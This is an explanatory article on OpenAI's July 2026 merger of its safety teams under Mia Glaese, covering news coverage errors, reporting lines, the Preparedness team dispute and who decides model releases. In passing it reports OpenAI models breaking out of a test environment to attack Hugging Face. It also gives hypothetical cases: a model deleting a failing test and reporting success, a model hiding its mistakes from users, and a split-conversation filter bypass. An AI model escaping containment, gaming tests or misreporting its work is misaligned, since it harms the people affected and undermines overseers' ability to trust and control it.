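# OpenAI's July 2026 merger of its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese

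## What OpenAI announced in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI changed its management so that the teams that study and limit the harm a new AI model could do report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, a research executive, already led the company's work on alignment, which is the research and training meant to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems organisation since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his post temporarily.

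The change of manager for OpenAI's safety staff drew attention outside the company because they sometimes have to tell colleagues who want to ship a model that it isn't ready. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety staff belong close to the people who build the models. Critics say a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The speed of OpenAI's releases may also matter more than how it organises its staff. These arguments all depend on what changed in July, and most of what outsiders know about that comes from one magazine article.

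### The WIRED report

On the evening of Friday 10 July, WIRED published Maxwell Zeff's *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which reported that Heidecke had told staff that week that he was leaving. Zeff did not quote Heidecke or say how he had told staff or why he was leaving.

Zeff's account of the new structure relied on a memo from Chen to staff, which WIRED had seen. Chen wrote that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title would change from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Jain would become interim head of safety systems, under Glaese. Chen also told staff that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and the time between releases had shrunk accordingly.

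In a separate statement to WIRED, Chen thanked Heidecke and said it was important to integrate safety work with the development of frontier models (the most capable models of their time). He also spoke of "an earlier and more direct role" for safety work in decisions about models, products and launches. Chen did not mention shorter release cycles in the statement as Zeff printed it.

Several outlets confused Chen's memo to employees with the public statement. The Next Web attributed the sentence about integration to the memo, though it came from the statement. Gizmodo made a more serious mistake by presenting the lines about faster training, which Chen wrote to staff, as something Chen had told WIRED. A reader of Gizmodo would conclude that OpenAI had publicly named its own release pace as a source of trouble for its safety teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving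 as part of company reorganization* (2026) said Heidecke had announced his exit in a memo seen by WIRED, but the only memo Zeff described was Chen's. Bloomberg's summary, which ran in India as ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle*, kept the memo and the statement separate.

OpenAI soon confirmed the main point on the record. Business Insider published its own article on 13 July, and the Chinese finance site 金融界 summarized it the next day in *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026). According to that summary, OpenAI said that Glaese would become vice president of research and safety and would integrate safety more deeply into the research teams. A spokesperson added that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do, and good research decisions require understanding what might go wrong. Glaese's title therefore does not rest on the memo alone,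 but reports of Jain's interim appointment all seem to trace back to Zeff.

### The four executives

Mark Chen has been chief research officer since March 2025. His background is in building models, and he was the first author of the 2021 paper on Codex, an early OpenAI system for writing computer code.

Before joining OpenAI, Mia Glaese worked at DeepMind, then Google's sister company, where she was first author of a 2022 paper on a chatbot called Sparrow. The lab trained Sparrow to follow a list of written rules, using people's judgements of whether it had broken them. This is alignment work in the usual sense, so the safety teams' new manager has experience in the field. Her new post is broader than Heidecke's because it covers research as well as safety.

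Zeff reported that Saachi Jain had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, but did not say which ones. Jain also co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 paper on "safe completions", a way of training a model to give whatever help is safe when a request is risky. Earlier models would either comply or flatly refuse.

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. He became head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left the post to cofound the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025) listed him as a contributor under that title the following spring. According to The Next Web, his work covered model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards, a training method that uses written rules to help score a model's answers.

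### What the safety teams do

OpenAI's names for its safety teams are easy to confuse, partly because they have changed so often. The current names date from 2023. Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, stepped down that July, and OpenAI eventually gave up looking for a successor and divided the work among new teams, according to the news item *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would handle the safe deployment of advanced models, Preparedness would assess the safety of the underlying models, and Superalignment would work on aligning AI more intelligent than people. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024.

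To illustrate the division of labour, suppose OpenAI is about to release a model that can write and run code for hours without supervision.

- Alignment staff try to train the model so that it does the job the user had in mind. They would worry, for instance, about a model that deletes a failing test and then reports that the program works.
- Safety systems staff try to get harmful results out of the model before strangers do, and they build safeguards such as filters that catch a request for malicious software.
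- Preparedness staff measure whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. Here they would want to know whether it can break into a well-defended network with little human help.

These jobs overlap in practice, and Heidecke's own work touched all of them. For example, a model's tendency to misreport what it has done is an alignment problem while researchers are training it and a safeguards problem once customers are using it. What Chen meant by "safety teams" is also somewhat unclear, because the jobs overlap and Zeff did not list the teams. Engadget noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier in 2026 to deal with severe risks, but did not say how that person fit into the new arrangement.

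### The week of the announcement

OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier the same week, after the US government approved it, a recent example of the shorter release cycles Chen mentioned. The model was OpenAI's most capable so far at agentic coding, in which a model plans, writes and runs code over many steps largely on its own. OpenAI said it also showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at the company, publicly said the same, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. The newsletter presents the reorganisation as OpenAI's response to that behaviour. Zeff reported both the reorganisation and the behaviour but did not describe one as a response to the other, and the parts of Chen's memo he quoted are about the pace of work in general.

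Two other senior people announced their exits that week. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026) reported that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, posted on 8 July (Chinese time) that he would leave on the 24th after nine years. He had been chief futurist for less than six months. Before that, he led the mission alignment team, which OpenAI created in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. The company disbanded the team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam wrote that he had no particular reason for leaving, but that he had been thinking about it for a long time and the moment felt right.

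The other was Fidji Simo, the CEO of AGI deployment, who had been on extended medical leave. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been running the product teams in her absence. He would keep that role and also take on "go-to-market" strategy, roughly how the company sells its products. CNBC reported on the same day as WIRED that Brockman was taking over the ChatGPT business, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. Simo's exit has an obvious medical explanation and is little evidence about safety. Still, OpenAI was changing who led its products and its safety work within days of each other, about a month after it had filed confidentially to list its shares.

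Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that three executives announced exits in April, including the heads of the Sora video app and OpenAI for Science, and that another did so in June. Because many people were leaving from different parts of the company, Heidecke's exit alone is weak evidence of a dispute over safety.

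### Points the coverage confused

Heidecke's last day is uncertain. Some accounts give 24 July, but that date almost certainly belongs to Achiam. It appears in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026), a DIGITIMES article about an unnamed "safety and policy" executive. DIGITIMES published the article on 9 July, more than a day before WIRED broke the news about Heidecke, and 24 July matches the date in Achiam's own post. The phrase "safety chief" in the headline made it easy to mistake the story for one about Heidecke. The newsletter aidatumpoint puts Heidecke's departure at the end of July but names no source, and Zeff gave no date. On 13 July Business Insider still described the departure as upcoming, and on 14 August Axios listed it among the company's exits, so the end of July is plausible but unconfirmed.

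The Next Web also contradicts itself on the order of events. Its subheading refers to a reorganisation "that follows his exit", but its first sentence says Heidecke left after the restructuring. The first sentence agrees with Zeff, who wrote that the departure followed the reorganisation. Nobody has reported when Heidecke decided to leave. Chen could hardly have named an interim successor without knowing that the post was about to become vacant. If Jain's appointment was in the same memo as the new reporting line, as Zeff's paragraph suggests, then Heidecke had probably given notice by the time Chen sent it. He may have decided to leave because of the plan, or before he heard of it.

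Some commentators filled that gap by suggesting a motive. Aidatumpoint claimed that OpenAI's departing safety leaders, including Heidecke and Achiam, all made some version of the same complaint, that the company's structure does not match its mission. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, did say something similar when he left in 2024. But Achiam made no such complaint in the post that 秦 reported, and Zeff attributed none to Heidecke. Gizmodo joked about the turnover but said it saw no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

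OpenAI kept the post of head of safety systems, and its holder reports to Glaese. Engadget wrote in its subheading that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role, which suggests that Glaese absorbed Heidecke's job. But it reported in the article that Jain was stepping into that job. The Next Web added that OpenAI was looking for a permanent head, which would fit the word "interim", but Zeff did not report a search.

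## Which reporting lines changed

Chen's July memo put OpenAI's safety teams under Glaese, but they had probably belonged to the research organisation since March. Before that, Sam Altman, the chief executive, oversaw them directly. If the reports about March are right, the July change added a manager between Chen and the head of safety systems.

### Altman's handover in March

The best source for the March change is the technology news site The Information, where Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati reported that Altman had "relinquished direct oversight" of the safety and security teams. He told staff on a Tuesday that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, and that OpenAI would wind down its Sora video app. Intelligibberish's blog post *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026) dates the end of Sora to 24 March, a Tuesday,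 so Altman almost certainly announced the handover that day.

The blog post, citing The Information, also reports that Chen took over safety and Brockman took over security. The post is a weak source in some respects. It says a "CRO" traditionally manages a company's exposure to losses. That describes a chief risk officer, who checks the risks other people take, but Chen is the chief research officer and is responsible for building the models.

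That mistake weakens the commentary more than the news reports. Chen's conduct in July fits the account. He wrote the memo that moved the safety teams and spoke for the company when their head left. An executive would be unlikely to do either for teams that reported to someone else.

As far as the reporting goes, Altman handed over direct oversight of safety because he needed the time for other things, a reason unrelated to safety. Chen's argument that safety work should sit close to model development came more than three months later, in the July statement. Intelligibberish objected at the time of the handover that safety had become subordinate to research and had no independent position. Critics made much the same complaint in July.

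The handover also separated security and safety, which had shared a boss. Security staff protect the company's systems and models from intruders, while safety staff deal with what the models themselves might do. Some problems involve both. During 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and tools. Building a test environment that models can't escape is largely a security job, and finding out why they tried is a safety job. After March, presumably no executive below Altman had authority over both.

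### Before March

The Information's phrase "direct oversight" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that Heidecke, as head of safety systems, reported to Altman. But it could also mean that Altman met the safety leaders regularly and made the big decisions while someone else managed them day to day.

Altman took a personal interest in at least one senior safety hire. In December 2025 he posted on X that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, according to Fortune (2025), and Altman warned applicants that it would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". This is only weak evidence about the reporting line, since chief executives advertise many kinds of jobs. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post in February 2026, so he had held it for less than two months when Altman handed over the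 safety teams.

A chart of managers would also leave out some important people. Sandhini Agarwal's influence, for example, came from leading the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends which safeguards a model needs, regardless of who her manager was. In April 2025, when she had led the group for two months, an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work".

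A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. This was one person's experience, about a year before Altman's handover, but if employees couldn't tell who was responsible for what, any reconstruction from news reports will have gaps.

### From March to July

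OpenAI has not publicly named Heidecke's manager between March and July, which is the biggest gap in what is known about the reporting lines. Chen is the obvious candidate, because if all of safety reported to him, the head of safety systems would normally have done so directly. But Chen could have placed another research executive between them.

That executive was probably not Glaese. Zeff wrote that the safety teams "will now report" to Glaese, which implies that they had not before. Glaese was leading alignment at the time, so alignment and the safety teams would have been separate groups within Chen's organisation.

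Whom Glaese reports to is also less certain than most accounts suggest. Aidatumpoint stated that Glaese reports to Chen but gave no source, and Zeff did not say so. The claim is very likely true, since a vice president of research would ordinarily report to the chief research officer, and Chen announced Glaese's new role. The table shows the reporting chain as far as the reports describe it.

| | Before 24 March 2026 | 24 March to early July | After the July memo |
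|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety systems | Heidecke | Heidecke | Jain, at first as interim head |
| That person's manager | Probably Altman | Not public, probably Chen | Glaese |
| Managers between that person and Altman | Probably none | Probably Chen | Glaese and, very probably, Chen |
| Executive over security | Altman | Brockman | Brockman, with no reported change |
| Head of preparedness | Scandinaro, from February | Scandinaro | Scandinaro until about the end of July, then no named head |

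If the likely entries are correct, the head of safety systems reported directly to the chief executive and, less than four months later, had two managers in between. Safety moved from Altman to the executive who runs research in March, then one level down under the same executive in July. For anyone who thinks safety staff should not answer to the people who build the models, the March change was the bigger one, although the July change got most of the attention.

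The extra level of management means Glaese can settle a disagreement before Chen or Altman hears of it. But a head of safety systems can still message Altman, and reporting lines don't show how often the two talk. Glaese may also be an ally, since she has spent years on alignment and might argue for a safety concern more effectively than Chen, who has all of research to run.

### In what sense safety and research merged

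Several outlets described the July change as a merger. The Next Web wrote that the restructuring "merges its safety and research teams under a single leader", and Engadget described an executive in charge of both. Readers could easily take this to mean that everyone who builds OpenAI's models now works for Glaese.

Zeff's report does not support that conclusion, because Chen stayed on as chief research officer. Glaese's old title also included the word "research", when the job was to lead alignment, so the word's presence in the new title is little evidence of what else Glaese runs. If sharing a boss counts as a merger, safety and research had already merged in March, under Chen.

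The July merger seems to have joined safety and alignment. Suppose that testers in safety systems find that a new model hides its mistakes from users, and the alignment researchers who trained it think the problem is minor. Before July, if the two groups couldn't settle the argument, it would probably have gone up to Chen. Now it would go to Glaese, who is responsible for both groups. This could get the problem fixed faster, but it also means that the testers would be complaining to the manager of the researchers who trained the model.

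Even this narrower description needs some care, because nobody listed Glaese's teams. The reports support the following.

- Safety systems reports to Glaese through Jain, under Chen's memo.
- Alignment probably still reports to Glaese. Zeff called the new job an "expanded role", which suggests that Glaese kept the old responsibilities, but the new title no longer mentions alignment. In August Axios cited a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization", so those lines may have moved again.
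- Preparedness may have moved under Glaese in July. Chen's phrase "safety teams" could include it, but Zeff did not mention it by name.
- Security went to Brockman in March, and no report says that Glaese took it over.
- The other research teams, including those that train new models from scratch, are Chen's responsibility. No report places them under Glaese.

Brockman continued to run the product teams after July, so the people who turn a model into a product still worked for a different executive from the people who test it.

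### The dispute over Preparedness

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to CTech's summary of the story, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI spread the team's work among existing groups, with different teams responsible for areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks. Brockman said that the company's technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

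On 18 August 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

After the denial, Engadget apologised for its original article and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web kept the text of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but put the denial above it and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

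The two accounts agree that Scandinaro had stopped running Preparedness, that OpenAI was still assessing catastrophic risks, and that separate senior people were responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. The Next Web added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether a team called Preparedness still exists and whether anything changed besides its leader.

In June, for example, a scientist who tests whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus worked on a team whose head was responsible for catastrophic risks in general. In August, the same scientist presumably worked for a biology lead who reported to Jain. OpenAI can say the scientist is still on the Preparedness team and the Financial Times can say the team is gone, though they might agree about what work the scientist does.

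They would disagree if the "existing groups" were outside the safety organisation. The Next Web assumed something like this in its original article, which said that senior people in the teams that ship the product now decide what to do about a dangerous model. OpenAI's statement contradicts that, because it says the leads report to Jain. Jain's oversight of all three areas also weakens the article's claim that no single team has the whole picture any more. But Jain also has to run the rest of safety systems, while a head of preparedness could give these risks full attention.

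OpenAI's own account isn't entirely clear either. Brockman talked about a restructuring, an odd word for one person changing jobs, though he may have meant the whole summer's changes. When a team loses its head and its leads report to the next manager up, the reporting lines have changed even if everyone stays in the same team. The evidence fits the claim that Preparedness lost its separate head and its work continued under Jain, so "disbanded" was probably too strong.

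Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI. According to The Next Web, he now works on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Self-improvement is also one of the three areas the spokesperson listed, so Scandinaro may be the lead who reports to Jain on it. He may equally be researching the subject without managing anyone. In its statement, OpenAI didn't name the three leads or mention plans for a new head of preparedness. The job seemed to be vacant seven months after Altman advertised it.

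Between March and August, a member of the Preparedness team could have seen the executive in charge of safety, the head of safety systems and the head of their own team all change. CTech, drawing on the Financial Times, reported frustration and burnout among OpenAI employees in general after the run of departures and reshuffles, but that doesn't show how safety staff in particular felt.

### Whether Jain's post became permanent

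Five weeks after the memo, the spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety," without the earlier "interim." This is the main sign that Jain's position changed after July.

This could mean Jain got the job permanently, but it could also be shorthand. WIRED had called Heidecke OpenAI's "head of safety" in a headline when his title was head of safety systems, and a spokesperson answering a story about Preparedness had little reason to mention that an appointment was temporary. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a permanent appointment or the end of the search that The Next Web reported in July. By 18 August Jain was clearly doing the job and the company was presenting Jain as its safety leader, but it was still unclear whether the appointment was permanent.

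It is also unclear whether Jain's job had become bigger than Heidecke's, because neither Engadget nor The Next Web said whom Scandinaro reported to while he ran Preparedness. If Scandinaro reported to the head of safety systems, Jain oversaw the same work Heidecke had, with one fewer manager in between. If he reported to Chen or Glaese, Jain had taken on responsibility for catastrophic risks that Heidecke did not have in his last months.

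## Who decides whether a model can be released

Jain reports to Glaese, but that doesn't mean Glaese decides whether a model is released. A reporting line determines who sets someone's priorities and judges their work. A decision right is the formal authority to approve, delay or stop something, and a company can give it to someone outside the reporting line. In many firms, for example, a sales director can't sign a large contract until a lawyer who reports to someone else approves it. In July, Chen promised safety work a more direct role in launch decisions, but Zeff quoted nothing that changed who makes them.

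Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive makes the decision. An internal committee gives advice first, and a committee of the board can intervene.

### The policy in force in July 2026

The main rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on model capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, was still in force when Glaese took over the safety teams. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, treated a revision as future work. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025.

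Constantin wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that most of the framework dates to December 2023. This understates the revisions in version 2, whose change log lists twelve changes, including new categories of danger and new paperwork for each release.

OpenAI reserves the framework for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm and sets two thresholds for each. The High threshold is for capabilities that make an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold is for those that could open an unprecedented route.

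| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
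| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for instance by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and have adequate safeguards before release | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

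The High requirements vary by category. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to outsiders. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before employees use the model on a large scale. For self-improvement, the specific guidelines require only security controls, such as protection against theft of the model.

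Critical is the more drastic threshold because it applies even to a model that OpenAI never plans to release. In Version 2, OpenAI did not set a standard for Critical safeguards and only promised to write one before any model reached that threshold. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had still not added the standard to the framework when it designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in September.

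The High standard is also looser than it may look. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not put a number on "sufficiently", so much depends on who makes the judgement. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called version 2 clearer than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

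### From test results to a decision

Every model that the framework covers first goes through automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to draw out dangerous abilities.

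If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wrote that the group would try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

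OpenAI doesn't name the staff who write the two reports. They very likely come from safety systems and Preparedness, so by August most of them probably answered to Glaese through Jain. The July change could therefore affect what the group reads, even though the group's formal role stayed the same.

The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, defined as "the CEO or a person designated by them". That person makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group taking part, so the group can't stop a launch by withholding its advice, or "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

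A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that it makes one identifiable person responsible for the outcome and keeps a committee from gaining a veto by being slow. But it also means the Safety Advisory Group can't block anything, so its influence depends on whether Altman, or whoever he has designated, would be uncomfortable overruling it.

OpenAI does not appear to have said whether Altman has designated anyone to decide on launches. If he chose Chen or Glaese, the same executive would manage the testers and decide whether to launch.

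The group isn't independent of management either. Leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, and the chair is supposed to rotate. OpenAI describes the members as leaders from different parts of the company, so Chen, Glaese and Jain could all be eligible. The framework doesn't list the members, and it is unclear who chaired the group after July. Agarwal, who led it in 2025, left the company that month. OpenAI has not published a voting rule, but the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", which suggests that a majority couldn't outvote the chair.

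OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI has added rules since July, mostly for the period before release. It said in August that a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing would alert the safety, security and research teams at once. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This gives staff the authority to stop an experiment without waiting for the chief executive, though the research team shares that authority with the safety team.

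OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the whole path from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage. That sounds weaker than version 2, under which the group reviews every covered deployment, but it also extends to research decisions, which version 2 mostly left out. The new document gives the group one clear power, which is to settle disagreements over whether to make a safety incident public.

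### What the rules assign to Jain's post

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group would oversee the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader", without mentioning the head of safety systems by title. In 2025 the phrase presumably meant Heidecke. After July 2026 it could mean either Jain or Glaese.

The title does appear in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, the company said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The newer document explains how OpenAI meets two sets of outside rules. It serves as the company's published safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), and as a public summary under the European Union AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

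The document mentions the head of safety systems once, in a list of people who may propose updates to it. The others on the list are the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's lawyers run the update process, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. As head of safety systems, Jain may therefore propose updates but has no stated right to hold back a model.

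The document states in general terms that OpenAI will not deploy a model without further measures if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for who makes that judgement. That appendix gives the final decision to the chief executive.

Not For Private Gain called the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. The group noted that OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking the newer framework, and argued that OpenAI had left its stronger promises out of it. The criticism is fair on some points. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to work with outside testers in certain circumstances, while the newer document says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. But the newer document sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident,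 and it covers manipulation, which version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dropped. It is also unclear whether a one-sentence reference to Appendix B makes the appendix enforceable.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee has more power over a model's release than any other body outside management. Most of that power comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for commitments recorded in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware.

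Not For Private Gain went through both agreements clause by clause and gives paragraph numbers for the terms. It is run by people who consider the restructuring "a major loss for the public", so its judgements about OpenAI's conduct call for some caution. The terms that matter most for a release are below, with their paragraph numbers in the California memorandum.

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It oversees the company's safety and security practices and has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions in that area (paragraph 9).
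- It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model (paragraph 11).
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, and can observe the company's board meetings (paragraph 10).
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders (paragraph 8).

The restructuring agreements go further than the Preparedness Framework. Under version 2 of the framework, the committee can demand reports and review decisions, but only the full board can reverse a decision. The agreements came later, and OpenAI made them with two state governments, so they presumably take precedence over the framework.

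The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that requests for more data before a "final review" had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that someone outside OpenAI's management can slow a launch. The phrase "final review" suggests that the committee routinely examines models before release, which version 2 does not require. But Not For Private Gain found no public details of when the delays happened or why.

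The exact scope of the approval right is also secret, since OpenAI has not published the contract that creates it, the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or its own definition of "safety and security". The company might need the committee's consent before every major release, in which case even a rushed launch would have to wait for the committee to meet. Or the committee might only have the right to step in, in which case the launch could proceed before it met. The committee's voting rules don't appear to be public either.

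There are also doubts about how much scrutiny the committee can provide. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they have their own staff. As of September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. They included Altman, whose release decisions the board is supposed to be able to reverse.

### A problem found days before a launch

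Suppose OpenAI plans to release a coding model on a Thursday. It has treated the model as High for cybersecurity, the Safety Advisory Group has recommended release, and Altman has agreed. Three days before the release, one of Jain's testers finds that a user can get working attack code past the filters by splitting the request across several conversations.

The tester tells Jain, and managers decide what happens next. OpenAI has promised to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected, but it does not specify who decides what counts as reasonable. Jain would probably make the first judgement. Glaese could overrule Jain in either direction, by dismissing the finding as something few users would encounter or by insisting that the advisory group hear about it that afternoon. Glaese could also ask alignment researchers to train the model to refuse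 such requests. Chen could find computing time for the fix or ask Altman to postpone the launch. Brockman, who runs the product teams, might argue for keeping the launch date.

None of them needs authority over the release to change how serious the problem sounds, how fast it gets fixed and who hears about it. If they all agree to delay, the launch will probably slip even if no committee acts.

If they want to go ahead, the Safety Advisory Group should reconsider its recommendation, which relied on a Safeguards Report that is now wrong. OpenAI has a fast-track procedure for urgent cases, in which the group's chair coordinates with leadership. The group might recommend releasing the model on Thursday with its cybersecurity abilities restricted to vetted customers, which would fit its instruction to keep recommendations targeted. Altman or the person he designates would then accept or reject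 the advice. Glaese and Chen have no formal part in this step unless they belong to the group or Altman has delegated the decision to them.

The Safety and Security Committee could stop the launch even if Altman wanted it to go ahead, but it would have to learn of the problem by Thursday. Version 2 gives the committee only "visibility into processes" and sets no deadline for telling it about a late finding. A tester who thought Jain or Glaese was withholding the result could use OpenAI's policy for raising concerns to report a possible breach of the framework. OpenAI promises to investigate such reports, but the framework does not require it to delay a launch during the investigation. Any employee can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

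If the tester instead found that the model could break into many well-defended systems on its own, the model might count as Critical, and OpenAI would have to consider halting its development as well as its release.

Suppose instead that the tester finds a milder problem, such as the model giving bad advice to people in emotional distress. This could hurt many users, but it falls outside the framework's three tracked categories, so version 2 doesn't require the Safety Advisory Group to review it. Jain, Glaese, Chen, Brockman and Altman would settle the matter among themselves, so whom Jain reports to matters a great deal for problems of this kind. The Safety and Security Committee might still be able to intervene, depending on what "safety and security" means in a contract that OpenAI hasn't published.

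## OpenAI's case for putting safety inside research

OpenAI defended the July merger by citing faster releases, the value of involving safety staff earlier, and the need for safety staff and researchers to understand each other's work. Together these make a fairly strong argument, though OpenAI didn't present them as one. Researchers make choices during training that affect how a model behaves. Safety staff who don't see a model until it is finished can do little about those choices, and shorter release cycles leave them less time to try.

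### Less time between releases

Chen explained the merger to employees in a memo that Zeff quoted. He wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training and releasing models faster.

Suppose safety staff need four weeks to test a finished model. If OpenAI releases a major model every six months, testing takes about 15% of the cycle, and staff can do it all at the end. With a release every eight weeks, the same testing takes half the cycle, so staff would have to start while researchers are still training the model. They would then need access to unfinished versions and someone to tell them when the plan changes.

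Faster releases also make projects overlap. Researchers might want advice on the next model while testers are still finishing with the current one. Somebody has to decide which comes first, and how much computing power to move from training to safety tests. This is presumably what Chen meant by coordination challenges, though Zeff quoted only two sentences of the memo, and Chen may have been more specific with staff.

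### What safety staff can do during training

In his statement to WIRED, Chen described "an earlier and more direct role" for safety. The Next Web took this to mean that safety staff would take part in decisions from the start, instead of acting as a final checkpoint before launch. "Checkpoint" was the outlet's word, but this is a fair reading of Chen's statement.

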